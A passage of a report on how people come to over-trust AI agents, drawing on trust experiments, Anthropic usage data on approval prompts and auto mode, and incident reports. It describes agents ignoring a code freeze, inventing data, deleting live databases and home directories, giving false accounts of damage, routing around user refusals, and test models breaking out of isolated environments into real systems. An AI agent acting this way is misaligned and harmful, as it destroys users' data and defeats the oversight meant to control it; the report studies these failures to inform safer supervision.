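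Participants let the assistant answer more often when they estimated its accuracy to be higher, and this estimate mattered more than their confidence in their own ability. Before seeing the assistant do anything, participants expected its accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher for each step up a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also expected slightly more of it. Familiarity with AI did not make these participants warier. This is consistent with Yue's case, in which expertise did not protect her, although a high score on a questionnaire indicates much less expertise than running a research team does.

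The transfer from grammar to travel planning was partial, at 3 or 4 points in 10, but those tasks are obviously different. A toy inbox and a real inbox look like the same task, so the transfer between them is probably larger. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from one question to another. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They use the term "human generalization function" for the relation between what people see and what they then expect. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks used to test language models.

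For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other at all. People generalised selectively, and in ways regular enough for a fairly small language model to predict from the text of the two questions. The authors give the example of two similarly worded sums, where someone who sees the model get one right may expect it to get the other right too. Their framework makes the danger of such inferences precise. Let t(x) be 1 if a model handles case x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let h(x) be the share of its work that consists of case x. Its performance in use is then the sum over all cases of

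h(x) × t(x).

An ordinary test uses a fixed mix of questions, but in real use people choose what to ask a model based on what they have seen it do. As a result, a better model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. If people see the limits of the first, they give it only arithmetic, and it is always right. If they conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it equal amounts of all three, it is wrong a third of the time.

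The same could happen with mail agents. An agent gets access to the real inbox only if it handles the toy inbox well. If compaction then makes it lose the approval rule, its owner is worse off than if they had chosen a less capable agent that failed the toy test.

When Vafa and colleagues compared actual models with their map of human expectations, larger models matched it better if mistakes did little harm. They matched it worse if mistakes did serious harm, because a short interaction made people overconfident about the largest models. GPT-4 was among the most capable models tested, and current models fail on different tasks. The researchers also predicted what people would entrust to each model rather than observing what they did entrust. The finding is therefore a reason to expect people to over-trust capable systems, but how much they do so today is unknown.

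### Rare failures learned from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish two ways of learning about a risk. Someone who reads in a drug leaflet how often each side effect occurs decides from description. Someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has no such summary and decides from experience. The two can lead to very different choices. People tend to give a rare event too much weight for its probability when they read about it, and too little when they learn about it from their own experience.

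Barron and Erev found in 2003 that people choosing repeatedly between a certain outcome and a gamble behaved as if the gamble's rare outcome hardly mattered. When the options were a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, people took the gamble 60% of the time, even though it lost 3.2 points on average. When the options were a sure gain of 3 or a 10% chance of gaining 32, they took the gamble only 28% of the time, even though it was the better bet. In a similar demonstration, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they preferred the sure loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble.

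People supervising an agent face much the same choice. Reading and approving each proposed action takes a little effort every time, while letting the agent run unsupervised usually does no harm but on rare occasions does a great deal. The experiments suggest that users will stop checking after a handful of uneventful sessions, even if they initially thought it was worth the trouble.

Psychologists disagree about why people who learn from experience often act as if rare events are less likely than they are. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) summarises an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the effect to sampling error. In a small sample, a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies, and often not at all, so people may be weighing what they saw sensibly. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events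 by more than sampling error can explain.

Under both explanations, someone whose trial had no failures gives failure no weight when deciding from experience. Seeing a representative number of failures should correct the problem if it is only sampling error. But if people also give too little weight to the failures they have seen, even a representative record of one disaster in 20 sessions may not worry them enough. A written failure rate might work better in both cases, because people who decide from a description tend to err on the side of caution about rare events.

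### Following a system after seeing it fail

Errors reduce trust, but sometimes much less than one would expect. In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. A fire alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

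The sample was small, and some participants may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. But Jones, Wong and colleagues found something similar in a calmer setting. In their first experiment, participants learned after each of four conversations that the adviser had argued for the wrong answer. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer in the fifth.

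Whether people follow an unreliable adviser seems to depend on how much they already know. Those participants had almost no confidence about the question they were discussing. In the third experiment, where participants were sure of their answer, the adviser with the same bad record persuaded only 21%. Someone lost in a smoky building also knows little that they could check a robot's directions against. Other research has found the opposite reaction, called algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even though it outperforms the alternative. So a user who sees a system fail during a trial may still draw the wrong conclusion from the failure.

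People can also notice an AI system's errors without trusting it less. In the experiments without feedback, participants resisted the adviser more often when it argued for false answers, at least on questions where they felt sure. Yet by the fifth conversation, participants with a consistently wrong adviser relied on it as much as those with a consistently right one. Jones, Wong and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a user may correct an agent's small mistakes on a toy inbox without ever revising their opinion of the agent.

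### From advice to delegated action

Participants in all of these experiments had little to lose. Jones, Wong and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and most of the people in their first three experiments were psychology students aged about 21. Li and Steyvers paid one cent per correct judgment. Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3. People may be more careful with their own mail than with a quiz, but none of these studies measured the difference. The experiments were also short. Five conversations or 50 trials in a single sitting may not resemble weeks of daily use, in which people form habits and forget their initial doubts.

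The advisers were also unusual, because Jones, Wong and colleagues had these chatbots argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible. In the last conversation, the chatbot always contradicted the participant, which gave the participant a reason to stop and think. An agent's user often has no such reason, since an agent that is about to delete a folder, for example, doesn't contradict the user.

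The largest gap is between taking advice and granting access. Advice has no effect until a person accepts it, and they can refuse each piece. A user who lets an agent delete mail makes one decision that covers thousands of later actions, most of which they will never look at. Biswas and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their participants could delegate an answer entirely, but they did so one answer at a time and saw the result before deciding about the next.

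## Usage records: how people supervise agents over time

Most experiments on trust last a single session, whereas companies that sell agents can observe people over months of real work. Much of the published data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default used approval prompts, which asked the user to allow such actions one at a time. Users could also turn on auto-approve, which lets actions run without a prompt.

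### From approving each action to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

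The rise in auto-approve could reflect growing over-trust. Users see many sessions go well and stop checking, although a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. Some of the added trust may still be justified. After 750 sessions without a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but only if the agent and the work stayed the same, which is unlikely over several months.

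Anthropic instead favours the explanation that experienced users supervise just as actively but in a different way. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, whereas those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Interruptions became more common among experienced users, which would not be expected if they had simply stopped paying attention.

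The reasons people gave for interrupting weaken this argument. Anthropic's model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work, but they may not notice a harmful command. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in.

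Stepping in also works better for some tasks than for others. Programmers can test code before releasing it and can usually go back to an earlier version. Yue was watching her agent but could not stop it from her phone.

Both of Anthropic's trends are also hard to interpret because people who dislike an agent stop using it. Someone who gives up on Claude Code after 20 sessions counts as a new user but never as an experienced one. These departures alone could produce the whole rise in auto-approve. Suppose two thirds of new users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and one third auto-approve 40%, for an average of 20%. If everyone in the cautious group leaves, the average rises to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits.

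The real effect is probably smaller, but the users at the far end of the curve are certainly unusual. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in mid-February, a person had to start about five a day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who abandon more sessions are probably also more likely to leave the product. Anthropic would have to compare the same accounts at their first and 750th sessions to separate changes in users' habits from changes in which users remain.

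The trend may also partly reflect the default setting. Everyone started with manual approval, so some of the users who later turned on auto-approve may have wanted it from the first day but taken a while to find it.

### The argument that people trust agents too little

Anthropic argues that users grant agents less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

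These numbers cannot be compared directly, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the other is the time the agent ran, and a fast agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR's figure is also based on a 50% success rate, which is a poor reason to leave an agent alone with anything valuable.

Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such cases, in which agents deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token, and tried to alter a live database.

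The companies making this argument benefit if customers accept it, though it could still be right. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly say that models can already do more than people ask of them. The same user may well supervise an agent too closely when it edits a file under version control and too loosely when it deletes something with no backup.

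Averages across all actions cannot show that combination. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but those roughly 8,000 actions may account for most of the potential loss. By Claude's estimate, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

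### Approval prompts and ways around them

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, replacing manual approval. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a piece of work. Anthropic interprets this difference as suggesting that many people approve commands by reflex.

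Even an attentive user would reject plans more often than commands, so reflexive approval is only one possible explanation for the difference. Disagreements about what to build come up in the plan, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Once the user accepts it, most of the commands follow from it. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in the 400,000 sessions, and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Yue's instruction doesn't fit this pattern well, because it concerned how the agent should work, which people tend to leave to the agent.

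Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts.

| Way of avoiding prompts | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users (June 2026) |
| Ever using bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Starting in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

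How much a rule allows matters more than whether a user has one. A rule that allows only a program for tidying code is fairly harmless. But 5% allowed every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two nearly equivalent, since a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of users have a rule this broad in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

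The 97% approval rate therefore covers the prompts that remain after users have removed many others, and people who want to answer the fewest questions contribute the least to it.

Even people who read the prompts can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, notes that prompts show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

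*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of software practitioners who use agents at work, drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission prompts over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. This is the pattern Yue described. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approved requests by default, while 47.7% said they read them carefully.

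One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Others approved requests because they had a deadline or too many prompts to read. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than trust. Restoring a user's doubts about an agent would not help if the user is approving its requests out of exhaustion.

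The participants were volunteers, some recruited through online communities, who described their own behaviour and may have overestimated how careful they were. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users often do not notice when their oversight lapses.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to test whether people would notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study, to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being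 evaluated but not what was being measured.

Testers refused the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only 6 that testers had refused.

The decline is consistent with harmless prompts teaching people to stop reading. But five out of six testers who saw the command early, before they had answered many prompts, also approved it. Fatigue can explain why the share who did not approve it fell from 17% to 5%, but not why that share was so low at the start. The low starting share fits the laboratory finding that people rely on AI systems before seeing any record of success.

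The decline may also have another cause. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it. If testers who approved quickly got through more prompts, the late group would have contained a larger share of people who were careless from the start.

The sampling error for the overall rate is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain how far the rate applies outside the study. The testers had none of their own work at stake and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the environment mattered. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People protecting their own files would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. But the testers knew they were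 being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and an employee rushing to meet a deadline might do worse.

Anthropic in effect tested human supervisors in a toy environment, so the result has the same weakness as a trial on a toy inbox. It is good evidence that many people approve prompts without taking in their content when nothing seems to be at stake, but it cannot establish how many would approve a command to delete their own mail.

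Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and it chose to compare auto mode with people clicking through prompts in a study. Its earlier account of auto mode is less favourable. When engineers tested the system on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17% of them. They wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

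### Whether an approval was a mistake

An approval rate does not show how many approvals were mistaken. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve refusal. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careless user will on average approve about 29 of the 30 that deserve refusal. To tell the two users apart, a researcher would have to know what each command did and whether the user wanted it done.

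The proportion of requests that deserve refusal is unknown but probably small. When Anthropic ran its checking system on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the system blocked 0.4% of them, and Anthropic counted these as false alarms. If harmful requests are that rare, even perfect supervisors would approve nearly everything. Refusals are also hard to interpret. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the limits the refusals were meant to set.

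Anthropic came closer to measuring mistakes by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

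People who had approval prompts still suffered serious harm they had not requested. But the percentages are of flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison therefore cannot show how often people approve harmful actions or whether the mode caused the difference.

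Logs from outside Anthropic have a similar limitation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. In another 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, usually to correct it or report a failure. These users were clearly checking the results, even if they had not checked each command.

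In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the final code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the agent may have done better work in those sessions, or users may have examined it less closely. Less careful review would matter because an automated scan found about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line in code from those sessions as in code people wrote themselves.

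Abandoned sessions missing from the logs could also make the average success score too high. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If users had abandoned 20% of all sessions before the logs captured them, and each of those scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

### Agents outside programming

Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's broader sample were in software engineering, and Claude Code's users are mostly programmers. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving an agent's actions to watching it work may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. Independent data from other fields are scarce and come from small studies rather than long-term records.

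In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. In the group that had to approve every action, participants allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unnecessary ones. About a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

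These participants were far more selective about what they approved than Anthropic's testers. One reason may be that the prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The participants also had only 18 decisions to make, and the unwanted actions were mostly less alarming than a clearly dangerous command. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome.

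A second group first chose a rule (always allow, ask first or never allow) for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions outside the tasks, they approved 67%. This rate was higher than in the group without rules. Yan could not determine why, and the comparison covers only actions that each participant's rules required the agent to ask about. Participants in both groups reported feeling highly in control, but they too had nothing real at stake.

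In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks on real websites with an agent's help. Participants performed 21.6% of the steps on tasks the researchers had set and 16.1% on tasks of their own choosing. Some hardly ever intervened, some took over late and finished the task, and others stepped in briefly and handed control back. Participants sometimes stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they could not undo, particularly on tasks where it had already gone wrong.

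Guo and colleagues found that these styles were consistent from task to task. If supervision is partly a stable habit, a change in the mix of users will change the average. This is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's rising auto-approve rate comes from individuals changing their minds.

Neither study followed people for months, and neither gave an agent unrestricted access to a real mailbox. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of programmers said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. This is only what they said they would do, however, and the people who do connect an agent to their email may be those who see the least risk in it.

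## Incident reports and what they can show

Most sessions in usage records end without serious harm. Incident reports start from failures, and some describe how well the agent had worked beforehand. Five incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 can be compared with Yue's by asking the same questions about each: whether the agent had succeeded earlier, what changed, what it could do, whether the user could undo the damage, and who gave the account.

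### Earlier success in five incidents

Chris Boyd's experience is the closest to Yue's. Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to compile a news digest and email it to him at 5:30 every morning. He then gave the agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports his claim that it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts. The digest had apparently worked, but only briefly, since Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) appeared on 4 February. It also tested almost nothing relevant to iMessage access, because an agent that sends its owner one email a day does not have to choose recipients or decide when to stop.

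In September 2026, a developer lost more than 48,000 files after asking Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work only on copies. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the repairs went smoothly. The other involved rebuilding a mirror, a copy of the project used for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the disk, and these led to the live files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, it deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 that it was meant to delete.

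Ten successes would be weak evidence even if the jobs were identical, and rebuilding the mirror was a different job. The developer also may not have seen all ten succeed beforehand, because TechRadar describes the jobs as running at the same time.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent about nine days building an application with Replit's agent in July 2025 before it deleted his live database. Problems had appeared before the deletion. Gizmodo reports that on day 7 the agent wrote that it had been "lazy and deceptive". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes unrequested changes and invented data by day 8, although Lemkin still felt positive that evening. By SaaStr's account, he told the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop making changes. He resembles the experimental participants who kept following an adviser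 after learning it had been wrong. But he had also put more than 100 hours into the project, which gave him a reason to continue even if he distrusted the tool.

No earlier trial is documented in the other two incidents. One involved PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

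In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes losing his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to stop other agents from filling his disk with temporary files. Fable began an unrequested review of its own design, which twice triggered a safety filter that handed the work to an older model. After the second handoff, Opus 4.8 wrote a script meant to delete only temporary files. To check that the script would not delete anything else, the agent ran it on the home directory, and the script deleted it.

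Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* notes that Guillemot uses agents frequently, which may have made him confident. But a good record with Fable would have been weak evidence about Opus 4.8, and he did not choose to switch models.

| Incident | Earlier success | What changed | What the agent could do | Did the user get the data back? | Who gave the account |
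|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Mixed, over about nine days | Lemkin ordered a freeze on changes | Alter the live database | Yes | Lemkin; Replit's chief executive responded |
| Boyd, early 2026 | A news digest, briefly | Access to iMessage | Message his contacts | Not applicable: messages already sent | Boyd |
| PocketOS, 2026 | None documented | Login details did not match | Delete live data and backups | Yes | Crane; the hosting company restored the data |
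| Home directory, August 2026 | None documented | The model changed during the task | Delete the user's own files | In part | Guillemot |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Ten of eleven jobs | Clearing out a mirror linked to live files | Delete the live files | Apparently not | An anonymous Reddit post, since deleted |

Only Boyd's case clearly follows the same sequence as Yue's, where a small success led the user to give the agent access to something more valuable. Whether users could recover their data depended on the systems around the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, restored the data, apparently in full. Guillemot had many of his files on GitHub, and another agent pieced together fragments of others from the disk. The developer with the mirror had no proper remote copy, and the deletion also destroyed the project's local version history.

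### Test settings connected to real data

More often in these incidents, someone wrongly believed the agent's work was separate from the valuable data. Lemkin assumed that his preview database was separate from the live one. At the time, Replit gave each application a single database for both, so his nine days of experiments were real use from the start.

According to the AI Incident Database, the agent at PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try changes before release. It ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that the agent used an access token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) it had found, and that the company had not realised the token allowed such deletions. The agent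 could therefore do whatever the token allowed, although nobody had meant to give it those permissions.

Alexey Grigorev made a similar mistake even though he teaches Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and databases. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he knew his course website so well that changing its infrastructure felt natural. He was using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second site, which was to share parts of the first one's network to save money. Fortune (2026) reports that everything seemed normal until he realised that the system was destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. His experience with the project did not cover the new laptop, where a setup mistake had left the software unable to distinguish real resources from those it could safely delete.

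Companies that test models professionally have made the same kind of error. To measure a model's hacking ability, they give it a fictional target in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems during such tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

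The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

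For someone with a toy inbox, an open connection to other data or services is the more likely problem. The messages in a test account may be worthless, but the agent can still do harm outside the account if it can reach anything that matters, such as the owner's address book or a calendar shared with colleagues.

### How reliable the accounts are

Some of these incidents are much better confirmed than others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called his agent's behaviour unacceptable and announced changes to the product. Railway restored PocketOS's data and changed its own safeguards. Both companies had reason to dispute false stories, so the deletions almost certainly happened. The only evidence for Boyd's case is his own account. The Reddit post about the 48,000 files is no longer available, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the loss only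 as an allegation.

Even when an incident certainly happened, its cause may be unclear. TechRadar's first article on the 48,000 files says the agent did not recognise the junctions as links. The second says the agent's cleanup script did protect linked folders, but only at the top level and not inside other folders, which would make the cause a faulty safeguard rather than an overlooked danger. Guillemot's posts say only that the "safe" script did not work, while the headline in Tom's Hardware blames a "variable collision", a conflict between names in the code. TechRadar's two explanations may be compatible, but a reader who wanted to prevent the failure would need the second.

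Retelling adds further errors. Gizmodo puts the Replit deletion on day 8, while Tom's Hardware puts it on day 9. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says Boyd's agent sent all 500 messages to random contacts, but Bloomberg reported that they went to Boyd and his wife.

The people and companies giving these accounts also have an interest in who gets blamed. Crane had customers who could not operate without his software, and he blamed his suppliers. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. This is plausible where a model believed throughout that its target was simulated, but less convincing for the four test runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic has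 arranged to discuss an independent review with METR, which could examine the full records.

An agent's own account of an incident is often the least reliable evidence. After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. This false claim nearly stopped him from recovering the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so it gave a confident answer about something it had no information on. It also said that it had "panicked" and destroyed "months of work", but the project was only nine days old.

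Crane's article emphasizes a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Like the apology from Yue's agent, it is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent wrote it only afterwards, when someone asked for an explanation.

An agent's message can still be a good reason to investigate. The message "I broke something" was correct, and the developer could compare the agent's file count with the disk. The logs of the agent's session survived on Guillemot's machine because they were in the temporary files, the one thing the script failed to delete. Logs of the commands that ran are better evidence than an explanation the agent writes later.

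### Uneventful uses and unreported failures

Incident reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot give a failure rate. Five incidents could mean a rate of one in 10,000 sessions or one in 10 million, depending on whether there were 50,000 sessions or 50 million. That difference matters to a user deciding whether to connect an inbox to an agent.

Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the total number of runs examined. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of the same test, so they are not independent. The rate also depends on how many runs had an open connection and gave the model a reason to look beyond its intended target. Anthropic does not say how many runs met both conditions. If only 60 did, for example,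 models would have broken into real systems in 10% of them.

Selective reporting of incidents also exaggerates the contrast between test environments and real use. If an agent deletes a toy inbox, the owner starts again and no newspaper reports it, whereas the story of an agent deleting a real inbox may reach millions of people. Published incidents would therefore show agents repeatedly failing on real data even if they failed just as often on toy data. To establish that real use makes agents less reliable, researchers would have to measure the same agent in both settings.

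An incident report that describes earlier successes does not prove that they led to the failure. An agent that rarely fails will usually succeed many times first, and most people whose agents never caused a disaster also saw them succeed early on. To find out whether good trials make users careless, a researcher would have to compare users who had them with users who did not, as the experiments on trust do.

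The stories that spread are also the dramatic ones. The Reddit post about the 48,000 files drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, and much of the interest was in the speed of the deletion and the agent's apology. Companies selling protection have a reason to repeat such stories. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, publishes a series of "horror stories" about coding agents. In one, an investor named Nick Davidov let an agent tidy his wife's desktop with permission to delete only temporary Office files, and it deleted 15 years of family photos. The story may be accurate, but Docker has no reason to include cases where an agent tidied a desktop correctly.

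Failures that are hard to notice are probably underreported. An agent that misfiles one contract a week may eventually do more harm than an agent that deletes a folder, but its owner may never discover the errors. Incident reports could therefore overstate how often agents cause sudden disasters relative to slow damage.

Incident databases make reports easier to find, but they do not remove these biases. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS summarises press reports, many of which trace back to Crane's article. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated summary. An incident that appears in a newspaper and two databases may have only one original source.

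### Possible failures and their routes

A single confirmed incident can show that a failure is possible, however rare it is. Lemkin's case shows that an agent can delete a live database after its user has ordered a freeze. Anthropic's case shows that a test environment can be open to the internet for months without its operators noticing.

A well-documented report can also show how the failure happened, which is more useful to someone setting up a trial than a failure rate from another person's system. Readers can then check for the same problem before their own agent fails. After reading about Replit, a user can find out whether the test database and the live database are the same. After reading about PocketOS, a company can search for tokens that the agent could find and check what each one allows.

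Fixing one cause of accidental deletion may leave others in place. Docker describes a case in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named with a single tilde (~), which many systems also use as shorthand for the user's home directory. When the agent tried to remove the folder, the computer interpreted the command as an order to delete the home directory. A fix for the tilde problem would not have helped Guillemot, who lost his home directory because a safeguard failed its own test.

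Routes to failure can also disappear as products change. In response to Lemkin's loss, Replit gave applications separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. Masad also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze while the agent was working. An old report is therefore a reason to check a product's current behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the fault remains.

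Boyd's report has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't explain what caused the 500 messages. It is a reason to be careful about connecting OpenClaw to a messaging account, but it offers little guidance on what to test first.

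## How test environments differ from real ones

In several of these incidents, the agent encountered something its user had never tested it on, such as a folder linked to live files or a list of contacts. A toy inbox leaves out many such things and differs from a real inbox in at least nine ways, each of which can hide a failure.

### Nine differences between a toy inbox and a real one

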